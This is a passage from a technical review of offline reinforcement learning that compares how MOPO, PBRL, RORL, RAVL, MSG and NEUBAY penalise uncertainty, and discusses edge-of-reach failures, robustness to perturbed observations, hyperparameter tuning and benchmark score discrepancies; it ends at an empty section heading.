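A good score against five attacks does not rule out a more effective one. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* reports that earlier defences based on smoothing the policy proved too weak against stronger attackers. One response was ATLA, which alternates between training the policy and training an adversary to attack it. RORL's attackers choose each perturbation separately and do not learn to plan over an episode. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) seeks a proven minimum for performance under any permitted perturbation, which RORL does not provide.

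Later results suggest that observation errors remain a serious problem for offline methods. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (Gao, Zhao and Liu, 2026) enlarged the dataset with points between neighbouring recorded states. With random noise of standard deviation 0.05 on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, plain IQL's score fell from 86.8 to 42.0, and IQL with the extra data fell from 88.3 to 43.0. Under a repeated gradient attack, the extra data raised IQL's score from 6.2 to only 12.4. *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (2026) describes a method that kept higher returns than IQL, TD3+BC and CQL as noise increased. Neither comparison included RORL, so they do not show whether newer methods outperform it.

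RORL also does not address changes in the environment itself, such as a heavier robot or a slippery floor. Its attack tests changed only the observations. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark library, lists RORL as a method for shifted observations and RAMBO, which trains its policy against an adversarial model of the environment, as a method for shifted dynamics. Errors in the actions, such as a motor that delivers the wrong torque, have received less attention. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) notes that policies trained offline are more vulnerable to these errors than policies trained online. It proposes further training online, which RORL's setting excludes.

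RORL assumes that the training data are correct and that errors begin only after deployment. Faulty training data call for different methods. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2024) introduced RIQL, a version of IQL that limits the influence of extreme errors in the training targets. In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) found that even robust algorithms can fail when the recorded observations are corrupted. They improved both IQL and RIQL with an optimiser that looks for network weights where small changes barely affect the loss. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to repair the dataset before training. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) combines the two problems by training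 on corrupted data and then perturbing the observations by up to 0.5 during testing.

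## How do the three measures of unfamiliar data compare, and how far can they be trusted?

MOPO, PBRL and RORL each compute a number that should be large where data are scarce. MOPO gets it from a learned model of the environment, while PBRL and RORL get it from several value estimates. The three methods also compute it at different states and actions, which matters as much as the formula because a method cannot penalise a state it never evaluates.

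| | MOPO | PBRL | RORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Largest noise that any network predicts for the next state and reward | Standard deviation of ten Q-values | Standard deviation of ten Q-values, and their minimum |
| Where training evaluates it | Simulated states a few steps from the data, with simulated actions | Recorded states, with the policy's actions | Standard deviation at slightly perturbed states, minimum at recorded ones, both with the policy's actions |
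| Where the penalty enters | Reward | Target for recorded steps, and an extra loss on sampled actions | Target for recorded steps (minimum), and an extra loss (standard deviation) |
| Main settings to tune | Penalty weight, rollout length | Two penalty weights and a schedule for one of them | Penalty weight and schedule, two smoothing weights, three perturbation sizes |
| What the theory assumes | A penalty never smaller than the model's error, and the best policy for the penalised model | Linear MDP, true values as targets for sampled actions, samples in every feature direction | Linear MDP, true values as targets, feature differences in every direction, similar values at neighbouring states |

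The two kinds of measure have different units. MOPO's $u$ combines predicted noise in positions, speeds and reward, and the weight $\lambda$ has to convert the result into lost reward. Noise in a reading that is irrelevant to the task counts as much as noise in one that determines whether the robot falls. The spread of Q-values is already in units of return, so differences that do not affect the return should not increase the spread.

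The spread of Q-values can also reflect uncertainty about later steps. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that in a deterministic environment, a recorded step shows its reward and next state exactly, so any remaining uncertainty about its value must come from the next state's value. The paper suggests that this is why PBRL works best when it penalises the next state's value, which excludes noise from fitting the recorded step. The paper's method, SCORE, performed about equally well whether it penalised the value of the recorded step or that of the next state.

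### Four test cases

The table below applies the three measures to four situations. The entries are inferences from the definitions and training procedures, not experimental results.

| Case | MOPO | PBRL | RORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common action, noisy outcome | Penalises it | Hardly penalises it | Hardly penalises it |
| Rare action, predictable outcome | Probably penalises it little | Penalises it in theory, but may miss it in practice | Same as PBRL |
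| State slightly off the data | Evaluates it if a rollout goes there | Never evaluates it | Penalises disagreement there, within a fixed distance |
| State far from the data | Rarely evaluates it, and may miss it | Never evaluates it | Never evaluates it |

For the noisy outcome, suppose again that an action gives a reward of 0 or 2 on the toss of a coin, and that the data contain ten thousand tries. The reward has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the next state is certain, MOPO's $u$ is about 1, and with $\lambda = 1$ the penalised reward is 0. The policy would prefer a guaranteed reward of 0.1, and more data would not change this. The Q-functions in PBRL and RORL give nearly the same estimate of the average, so their penalty is small.

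Suppose the data contain three tries of the rare action, all with identical results. MOPO's networks may learn to predict little noise, so the penalty will probably be small. This helps if the outcome really is fixed, because MOPO can then exploit an action that the data rarely contain. But an action that fails one time in ten still has a 73 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row. PBRL's theory is more cautious. In its tabular formula with $\lambda = 1$, an action tried three times gets half the penalty of an action that never appears, however consistent the results. PBRL's trained networks may not follow the formula, because they are all trained on the same three records and could agree after fitting them closely.

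At a state slightly off the data, MOPO's penalty depends on the noise its networks predict there. PBRL trains only at recorded states, so its networks extrapolate the values elsewhere. RORL also trains at unrecorded states, but only close to the data. In its benchmark runs, it perturbed each sensor reading by at most 0.01 standard deviations.

MOPO's short rollouts seldom reach states far from the data, and its model is not trained to predict large noise there if they do. PBRL and RORL do not evaluate such states. All three methods apply their penalties only during training, so the deployed policy outputs an action for whatever state it observes without checking uncertainty.

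D4RL's robot tasks cannot test the coin-toss case. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) notes that these tasks are deterministic, so a model's errors come entirely from missing data or the model's limits. This helps explain why MOPO's penalty works on the benchmark. Because there is no real noise to predict, the network's noise prediction is in effect an estimate of its own error. MOPO's good scores are therefore no evidence that it copes with noisy outcomes.

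Benechehab and colleagues also question whether an ensemble is necessary. They trained a model that predicts the components of the next state one at a time, with each prediction depending on the earlier ones. Such a model can learn, for example, that the sine and cosine of a joint angle must be consistent with each other. On D4RL, a single well-calibrated model of this kind gave better results than an ensemble.

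### How well do the penalties track the model's errors?

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared MOPO's penalty with several others. One was the *ensemble standard deviation*, the square root of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2\big) - \bar\mu^2$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation that network $i$ predicts, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. This adds the average predicted variance to the variance of the predicted means, so it combines predicted noise and disagreement.

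In the earlier example, five networks predicted a robot's next speed. In one case they agreed on a noisy outcome, and in the other they confidently disagreed. MOPO's penalty was 0.5 when they agreed and 0.1 when they disagreed. The ensemble standard deviation is 0.5 when they agree and $\sqrt{0.01 + 2} \approx 1.42$ when they disagree, so it penalizes disagreement more.

Lu and colleagues tested the penalties in two ways. First, they trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured the models' errors on other datasets for the same robot. Second, they trained policies without any penalty, selected the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed the model-generated steps in the real simulator. The second test covers the kind of error a penalty is meant to prevent. The table gives rank correlations between penalty and error, where 1 means that the penalty ranks all predictions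 in the order of their errors.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | Hopper, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest distance between two predictions (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

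MOPO's penalty did better than its definition might suggest and was only slightly behind the ensemble standard deviation, but all the penalties were less reliable on HalfCheetah when the policy had exploited the model. A high rank correlation also does not mean that the penalty is large enough. MOPO's theorem requires the penalty to be at least as large as the error everywhere, which these tests did not check.

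The penalties were better at detecting model errors than distance from the data. Lu and colleagues labelled the 10 per cent of simulated steps with the largest model errors and, separately, the 10 per cent farthest from any recorded state-action pair. They then calculated how often each penalty ranked a random labelled step above a random unlabelled one. MOPO's penalty did so 89 per cent of the time for errors and 76 per cent for distance. The ensemble standard deviation did so 90 per cent of the time for errors and 79 per cent for distance.

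A penalty can therefore be low far from the data. This is dangerous if the model is wrong there, but Lu and colleagues think it may also help explain why model-based methods succeed, because the model sometimes predicts unfamiliar steps accurately. They found that errors during a rollout could come in spikes rather than build up steadily, and that the simulated robot could return to realistic states after a spike.

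They therefore recommended longer rollouts with larger penalties. Their method averaged a score of 49.0 over 12 D4RL datasets, using the ensemble standard deviation, 20-step rollouts and an automatically adjusted penalty weight, with the same settings for every dataset. Their own run of MOPO averaged 34.2, even with settings chosen separately for each dataset.

An automated search for the best settings on each dataset raised the average score to 65.2. The selected settings used an ensemble standard deviation or variance as the penalty on nine datasets and MOPO's penalty on three. On Hopper's medium dataset, the score rose from 17.3 to 69.3 with 42-step rollouts and a penalty weight of 37. The search changed the penalty, its weight, the rollout length and the number of networks together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the choice of penalty.

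A result on Hopper suggests that ranking uncertainty correctly is not enough. The search got good results with the ensemble standard deviation but never with the ensemble variance. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so for a single predicted quantity they rank state-action pairs in the same order but make the penalty grow at different rates.

*Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) keeps MOPO's framework but bases the penalty on a distance measure from a learned dynamics model. This penalty is still only an estimate of the model's error.

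### Why can a perfect model make performance worse?

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance often collapsed when the real simulator replaced the learned model in MOBILE, a later method that also penalises uncertainty about the dynamics. If model errors were the only problem, this change should have improved the policy. In a deterministic environment, a perfect model has no error, no disagreement and no predicted noise, so the penalties in MOPO and MOBILE would both vanish and the two methods would become the same algorithm.

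The table gives normalised scores with a learned model and with the true one. It includes RAVL, the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned | MOBILE, true | RAVL, learned | RAVL, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
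| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

The short rollouts cause this. Suppose an agent moves along a line by at most one position per step, the data cover positions 0 to 3, and every rollout has two steps. The agent can reach position 5 only at the end of a rollout, by going from 3 to 4 to 5. No simulated step starts at position 5, so training never updates the values there, but it still uses them in the target for moving from 4 to 5.

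If the network outputs 50 at position 5 and all rewards are zero, moving right from position 4 gets a value of $0.9 \times 50 = 45$, and moving right from position 3 gets 40.5. The policy learns to head for position 5, even though there is no reward there. The unrecorded jump in the corridor led to the same failure, but here the false value belongs to a state that the agent never acts in.

Sims and colleagues call a state *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it at the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier. MOPO's theorem concerns the best policy for complete episodes in the penalised model, so it does not address the problem of edge-of-reach states. The program learns from rollouts of one or five steps, which may not contain enough information to find that policy.

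The researchers tested their explanation in a simple two-dimensional world where the agent's action is added to its position. Rollouts lasted 10 steps and full episodes lasted 30. Even with the true dynamics, value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. The researchers then supplied correct values at edge-of-reach states only. Correcting these values, which affected 0.4 per cent of the states in training, solved the problem.

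They also looked for the problem on D4RL with a learned model and no penalty. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, the Q-values grew so large that false rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain them. The model's rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones, so the policy was clearly not exploiting inflated rewards in this case.

Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked mainly by accident. Models tend to be uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also lie, so penalising uncertainty discourages the policy from going there. The penalties correlated positively with disagreement among Q-functions, which supports this account but does not prove it. The results on HalfCheetah's medium data, where using the true model did almost no harm, show that the problem's severity depends on the task. MOPO's tests on jumping and turning cannot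 distinguish between the two explanations, since removing the penalty would expose the policy to both model errors and edge-of-reach states.

RAVL removes the penalty on the dynamics, trains several Q-functions on the simulated data, and uses their minimum in the target. It also uses EDAC's loss to keep the Q-functions different. RAVL therefore combines MOPO's simulated experience with a measure of uncertainty much like RORL's. In the two-dimensional world, the Q-functions' estimates differed from one another far more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere.

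Taking the minimum over the Q-functions has a different effect on simulated data than on recorded data. With recorded data, the policy's actions may differ from the recorded ones, so the Q-functions disagree about unfamiliar actions. With simulated data, the policy itself chose the actions, so the Q-functions disagree mainly at states where the rollouts stop. This leaves the policy freer to depart from the recorded behaviour. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that RAVL was sufficient on D4RL because models of its robots are very accurate. Where the model is poor, a method may need both kinds of penalty.

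### Should Q-functions share a target?

RAVL and RORL each train all their Q-functions on one shared target. Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that shared pessimistic targets can turn a penalty into a bonus. Each Q-function starts with random errors, and training spreads an error at one state-action pair to others with a weight that can be negative.

Suppose the errors at two state-action pairs have standard deviations of 1 and 4, and the second error affects the first pair with a weight of −0.5. With a shared target, the algorithm combines the two standard deviations directly, which gives a penalty of $1 - 0.5 \times 4 = -1$, and subtracting this penalty raises the value. With independent targets, each Q-function first combines its own errors, and the algorithm then takes the standard deviation of the results. If the errors are uncorrelated, the penalty is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2 \times 4^2}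 \approx 2.2$. Independent targets cannot turn the penalty into a bonus in this way, because a standard deviation is never negative.

Ghasemipour and colleagues then compared their method, MSG, which uses independent targets, with two versions that used shared targets. The programs differed by two lines of code. On the simulated robots with four Q-functions, sharing the mean minus the standard deviation did worse than using a single Q-function, while sharing the minimum did as well as MSG. With 64 Q-functions, the shared minimum scored much lower on seven of 12 datasets than it had with four, while MSG's scores did not change.

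A larger ensemble also helped MSG in the AntMaze tasks, where both shared versions failed at either ensemble size. On the two datasets for the largest maze, MSG scored 72.6 and 71.4 with 64 Q-functions, and 46.8 and 58.2 with four. IQL scored 39.6 and 47.5.

These experiments did not include PBRL or RORL. PBRL's separate targets let disagreement about later steps carry back to earlier ones. With RORL's shared target, much less of this disagreement carries back, so the standard deviation probably measures something different in the two methods. RORL compensates by using the minimum, which lowers the target.

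Even with independent targets, ensemble disagreement was not enough in every task, and MSG sometimes needed an extra term like CQL's. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this term necessary when the data were narrow, as with expert demonstrations, and for Hopper and Walker2d, where a small deviation can have large consequences. They suggest that an ensemble cannot evaluate poor actions accurately if the data contain no examples of them.

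They also tried ensembles that need less computation, including one whose members share most of a network and differ only in their final layer. With 64 members, this trained about eight times as fast as separate networks. It was competitive on the robot tasks but failed in the mazes with most settings. Li and colleagues used a similar design for their walking robots, but for a model of the dynamics, so the maze results do not show that it was a poor choice there.

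### How much do the scores depend on tuning?

Researchers usually try several settings in the simulator before they publish a score. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica et al., 2025) argues that this makes scores hard to compare, because researchers tune some methods much more than others. It defines a method as an algorithm together with a range for each setting, which must stay the same for every dataset.

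By that standard, changing the search range for a new task creates a new method. PBRL used far smaller penalty weights for the simulated hand than for the walking robots, so a fair test would have to search a range that includes both. RORL has three perturbation sizes, each of which could be 0.001, 0.005 or 0.01 in its benchmark runs, so there are up to 27 combinations before anyone adjusts the weights.

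To measure the effect of tuning, Jackson and colleagues trained 20 policies per algorithm with randomly chosen settings. They then repeatedly drew eight of these policies and simulated choosing one to deploy. A selection algorithm tested one policy at a time for a single episode, and the researchers recorded the true average return of the policy that looked best so far. This shows how good a policy someone could expect to find after, say, 10 or 100 test episodes.

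More testing did not always help at first. On Hopper's medium dataset, some policies had a lower average return than others but a higher return in their best episode. When each policy had been tested for only one episode, a lucky result could make one of these *distractor policies* look like the best choice.

None of the ten algorithms tested did well on all nine datasets. The most competitive were IQL and ReBRAC, a successor to TD3+BC that uses separate cloning terms for the policy and the value estimates. The model-based methods MOPO, MOReL and COMBO did poorly on every task other than robot locomotion. On those tasks, none of the three ranked above sixth or beat behaviour cloning, however many test episodes were available. Of the D4RL tasks, the papers that introduced these three methods had covered only locomotion.

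Jackson and colleagues then combined MOPO's model with ReBRAC's way of training a policy. The resulting method, MoBRAC, beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three. This suggests that at least part of MOPO's weakness comes from how it trains its policy rather than from its model.

The comparison did not include PBRL or RORL. The closest methods it covered were SAC-N and EDAC. A separate check of the new implementations on locomotion data shows that such methods can be fragile. On HalfCheetah's expert data, EDAC averaged 2.3 over five training runs, whereas Yang and colleagues quote an original EDAC score of 106.8. On Hopper's expert data, MOPO scored 2.2 and behaviour cloning scored 109.5.

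Two details complicate the results for MOPO. Jackson and colleagues present the uncertainty penalty in their unified algorithm as following MOPO, but their formula uses disagreement among the models' predictions. They also note that earlier model-based methods, including MOPO, were given the environment's rule for when an episode ends. In tasks such as Hopper, this rule reveals when the simulated robot has fallen. They kept the rule to make their results comparable, but called it an unrealistic assumption and advised against using it in future.

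### Why do scores for the same method differ between papers?

D4RL's datasets have changed since 2020, so scores from different versions are not comparable. The table shows results on Hopper's medium dataset for MOPO, and for behaviour cloning where the same paper reports it.

| Source of the score | Dataset version | MOPO | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | v0 | 28.0 | 29.0 |
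| Lu and colleagues | v0 | 17.3 ± 6.3 | |
| Bai and colleagues | v2 | 38.3 ± 34.9 | |
| Sims and colleagues | v2 | 62.8 | 54.1 |
| Jackson and colleagues | v2, judging by the cloning score | 46.6 ± 51.1 | 55.7 |

The score of behaviour cloning, a simple algorithm, almost doubled between versions, which suggests that the newer data contain better behaviour. The variation in MOPO's scores on v2 must have other causes, such as different settings, different implementations or chance. Their standard deviations are 35 and 51, so a few training runs give little information about MOPO's typical performance.

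Even a single table can mix dataset versions. Lu and colleagues list MOReL's score of 95.4 on this dataset beside MOPO's 28.0, and note that the MOReL result comes from the better v2 data. RORL's v2 score of 104.8 is 77 points above MOPO's original score but only 42 points above MOPO's score in Sims and colleagues' table.

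## Do these methods keep the policy close to the data?

MOPO, PBRL and RORL have no cloning term in their standard form, and their uncertainty penalties may or may not keep the policy near the recorded actions. Offline methods are often described as keeping the policy near the recorded behaviour. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, describes them as typically balancing improvement against "staying close to the available data". This description fits TD3+BC, which has a cloning term.

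### Three meanings of "close"

A policy can stay close to the data by imitating the recorded actions, by staying within their support, or by staying where the estimates are trustworthy. Suppose a motor accepts settings from 0 to 1, and in one state the data contain 900 records of the setting 0.2 and 100 of 0.8.

Behaviour cloning with a squared-distance loss would output the average, 0.26, whatever the rewards were. A support constraint would let the policy choose the better of 0.2 and 0.8, but not 0.5, which the behaviour policy never used. An uncertainty penalty could allow 0.5 if the estimates are reliable between the recorded settings. It could also discourage 0.8 if 100 records are too few to estimate its value reliably. The trustworthy region can therefore include actions outside the support and exclude rare actions inside it.

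If all 1,000 records contained 0.2, these differences would largely disappear. Imitation would give 0.2, the support would contain only 0.2, and the estimates would probably be reliable only near 0.2.

MOPO's theory defines closeness by trust. For any limit $\delta$, Yu and colleagues consider all policies whose total estimated model error $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is at most $\delta$. If $\pi^\delta$ is the best of these policies in the real environment, MOPO's policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

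$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \eta(\pi^\delta) - 2\lambda\delta$$

The behaviour policy affects this formula only because it determined which data the model learned from. Jin and colleagues likewise note that their theory of pessimism does not require the learned policy to resemble the behaviour policy.

### What the three methods do in practice

Yu and colleagues designed MOPO to be able to leave the support of the data, and it did so in the jumping task. They also suggested adding the policy constraints of BEAR and BRAC to improve MOPO on narrow datasets, which would be unnecessary if MOPO's penalty already kept the policy near the recorded actions.

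MOPO can stay closer to the data than its designers intended. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested it in a two-dimensional world where the data covered only a diagonal band around the starting positions. Rewards and model uncertainty were both high towards the upper right, and MOPO's policy did not reach that region.

The paper's method, ORPO, trains an extra policy that earns a bonus for uncertainty and uses it to generate rollouts. It then replaces the bonus with MOPO's penalty and trains the final policy on the relabelled data. Unlike MOPO's policy, this one reached the high rewards. Both methods penalise uncertainty when training the final policy, so the penalty alone probably does not explain MOPO's lower rewards. MOPO's rollouts may have given it too little experience of the region beyond the band.

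Bai and colleagues describe PBRL as "purely uncertainty-driven" and without explicit policy constraints. They also conclude from their measurements on Walker2d that the learned policy avoids actions with high uncertainty. At a recorded state, the most reliable estimates are usually for actions similar to the recorded ones, so avoiding uncertainty tends to keep the policy close to the data even without an explicit constraint. They say that CQL imposes an implicit policy constraint by lowering the values of unrecorded actions. PBRL's graded penalty has a similar but milder effect.

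RORL comes closest to the common description of these methods as keeping the policy close to the data. When it smooths the Q-functions at perturbed states, it uses only recorded actions. Yang and colleagues explain this choice by saying that, near the dataset, the policy's actions should be close to the behaviour policy's. However, the choice affects only the Q-functions. The policy's smoothness term compares its actions at neighbouring states with each other, not with the recorded actions.

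RORL and SAC-N share their main training target, which uses the minimum of several Q-functions' estimates. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* reports that with ten Q-functions on HalfCheetah's medium data, taking this minimum lowered the values of random actions much more than those of recorded actions. This favours recorded actions, but the trained policies' actions still ranged more widely from the data than CQL's did.

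### The penalty coefficient as a dial

The penalty's weight, $\lambda$, determines how much return is given up to reduce uncertainty. Suppose a walking robot's dataset contains both expert episodes and episodes of random movement, and training could produce any of four policies. The figures below are invented. The last four columns show the return in the model minus $\lambda$ times the total uncertainty, with the highest result in bold.

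| Policy | Return in the model | Total uncertainty | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=5$ | $\lambda=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a model error | 150 | 60 | **150** | 90 | −150 | −1,050 |
| Improve on the expert | 110 | 10 | 110 | **100** | 60 | −90 |
| Walk like the expert | 100 | 6 | 100 | 94 | **70** | −20 |
| Stand still | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19 | 15 | **0** |

Without a penalty, the policy exploits the model's error. With a small penalty, it improves on the expert, and when the penalty weight $\lambda$ is between 2.5 and 16, it walks like the expert. Above 16, it stands still. Standing has the lowest uncertainty here because expert and random episodes both start from standing, so the data cover it densely. Li and colleagues' walking robot also often stood still under a heavy penalty.

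If the dataset contained only steady expert walking, a large penalty would favour the expert's gait because standing still would be less familiar. A large penalty therefore produces imitation only if the demonstrated behaviour is also the least uncertain.

Penalties on values can have the same effect. Suppose a poor action worth 5 appears 9,999 times in some state, and the expert's action, worth 8, appears 99 times. PBRL's tabular formula gives them penalties of $0.01\beta$ and $0.1\beta$. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 33, the poor action has the higher penalised value.

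MOPO's theorem is consistent with this loss. If the expert in the table had produced the data, the theorem at $\lambda = 20$ would guarantee a return of at least the expert's return minus 240 ($2 \times 20 \times 6$), so MOPO could still do worse than the expert.

*Relative pessimism* avoids this problem by judging each policy on how much better or worse it is than the behaviour policy. Suppose the data are consistent with two environments:

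| Policy | Return in environment 1 | Return in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 10 | 50 |
| Alternative | 12 | 12 |

Ordinary, or absolute, pessimism picks the alternative because its worst return is 12, while the behaviour policy's is 10. In environment 2, this choice gives a return 38 lower than the behaviour policy's. Relative pessimism instead compares policies by their worst difference from the behaviour policy. This is −38 for the alternative and always 0 for the behaviour policy itself, so relative pessimism keeps the behaviour policy.

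*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses relative pessimism to prove that, under an assumption about the value functions, the learned policy is no worse than the behaviour policy for any non-negative setting of its main coefficient. Absolute pessimism gives such a guarantee only for some settings. *ARMOR* (2022) extends relative pessimism to a baseline policy of the user's choice. In *MAHALO* (2023), a version with absolute pessimism was more sensitive to its settings than the relative version. So a method meant to fall back on the recorded behaviour where the data leave the right action uncertain needs a comparison with that behaviour in its objective, which MOPO, PBRL and RORL do not include.

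### Averaging over plausible environments

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to pessimism. Its algorithm, NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), has no uncertainty penalty.

A two-armed bandit where each pull gives a reward of 0 or 1 shows how penalizing uncertainty can keep a policy close to the data. The data contain pulls of only one arm, which gives a reward of 1 half the time. An ensemble of reward models trained on these data is about ten times as uncertain about the unseen arm as about the recorded one. With a large enough penalty, the agent always pulls the recorded arm, even if the other would give a reward of 1 every time.

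Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of environments consistent with the data, $P$ a probability distribution over them, and $J(\pi,m)$ the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $m$. A fully pessimistic agent and a Bayesian agent solve different problems:

$$\max_\pi \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} J(\pi,m) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P}\big[J(\pi,m)\big]$$

MOPO's reward penalty is a softer form of the pessimistic problem. In the Bayesian problem, the agent does not know which environment it is in, but its observations give it clues, so it can gain by trying the unseen arm and remembering the result.

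Suppose an episode has 100 pulls, and the Bayesian agent tries the unseen arm ten times before settling on the better arm. If the unseen arm gives a reward 90 per cent of the time, the Bayesian agent collects 90 rewards on average, compared with 50 for the pessimistic agent. If it gives a reward only 10 per cent of the time, the Bayesian agent averages 46 and the pessimistic agent still averages 50. Ni and colleagues also found in their experiment that exploration reduced the total reward slightly when the unseen arm was worse and increased it much more when the unseen arm was better.

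The agent's policy is a recurrent network, so it can adapt by using information from earlier steps of an episode to choose later actions, without changing its weights. NEUBAY represents $P$ by an ensemble of 100 learned models and trains the policy in rollouts from all of them, using one model per rollout. The policy therefore learns to infer which model best fits its observations.

### Why does NEUBAY need long rollouts?

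Removing the penalty leaves the policy exposed to false values at the end of short rollouts, the edge-of-reach problem that Sims and colleagues described. NEUBAY reduces this problem by making the rollouts much longer. After $H$ simulated steps, the target for the first action is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j r_{j+1} + \gamma^H Q(s_H,a_H)$$

where $s_H$ and $a_H$ are the final state and action. (NEUBAY's Q-function also takes the history as input.) If $Q$ is 100 too high at the end and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 95 too high after 5 steps, 13 too high after 200, and less than 1 too high after 500.

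Longer rollouts give the model's errors more time to accumulate. To limit this, Ni and colleagues normalise the activations inside the model, which restricts how far the predicted state can move in a single step, and stop a rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. NEUBAY therefore still uses uncertainty to restrict training to regions where the model is trustworthy, but it does not deduct anything from the reward.

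In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When Ni and colleagues lowered the stopping threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, rollouts shrank to roughly 1 to 10 steps. The average score on 12 D4RL robot datasets then fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and value estimates in the failed runs were far too high.

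### Results on 33 datasets

The next table compares NEUBAY's average normalised score with the best average among the conservative methods. The NeoRL benchmark uses the same three robots as D4RL but has narrower data. The AntMaze comparison includes only model-based methods.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
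| D4RL simulated hand | 6 | 21.1 | 35.2 |
| D4RL AntMaze | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY achieved the highest mean score yet on seven of the 33 datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. On the D4RL robot tasks, it beat a tuned version of MOPO, which averaged 70.3. The comparison did not include PBRL or RORL. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per dataset in the true environment, so these scores have the same weakness as the earlier ones.

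NEUBAY's results depended strongly on the data. It was among the best methods on five of seven datasets with medium quality and moderate coverage, and on five of 11 low-quality datasets. The low-quality group only partly supports the lesson of the bandit, because it includes two door-opening datasets where NEUBAY scored 0 while other methods reached 11.3 and 24.0.

Conservative methods did better on narrow data, where NEUBAY was among the best on only three of 15 datasets. On Hopper's medium dataset, NEUBAY scored 54.2, while the best method scored 110.8. On human demonstrations of twirling a pen, it scored 20.8, while ReBRAC, which includes behavior-cloning terms, scored 103.2. In the two largest mazes, NEUBAY scored almost nothing, while the best conservative method scored about 60.

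Ni and colleagues also put an uncertainty penalty back into NEUBAY and varied its weight $\lambda$. They divided the uncertainty by its average over the dataset, so their values of $\lambda$ are not comparable with MOPO's.

| Dataset | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.04$ | $\lambda=0.2$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 37.0 | 35.6 | 32.7 | 19.3 | 1.2 |
| Walker2d random | 34.1 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
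| Hopper medium | 54.2 | 52.2 | 105.8 | 74.0 | 64.8 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 114.8 | 114.4 | 113.5 | 110.3 | 110.1 |
| Average of 12 D4RL robot datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |

With the largest penalty, the policies trained on random data scored about as low as a random policy, while the one trained on Hopper's medium-expert data stayed above expert level. This is consistent with a heavy penalty pushing the policy towards familiar behaviour, but scores don't measure how similar the actions were to those in the data. A moderate penalty nearly doubled the score on Hopper's medium data. In the mazes, every penalty tested made the results worse.

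NEUBAY's gain from adapting during an episode is less clear. Removing its memory lowered the average score from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL robots but raised it from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. Memory mattered far more in the four mazes where NEUBAY had some success. Without it, the average there fell from 43.2 to 1.3. On the robot tasks, most of NEUBAY's performance seems to come from long rollouts in a good model.

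### What exploration could cost

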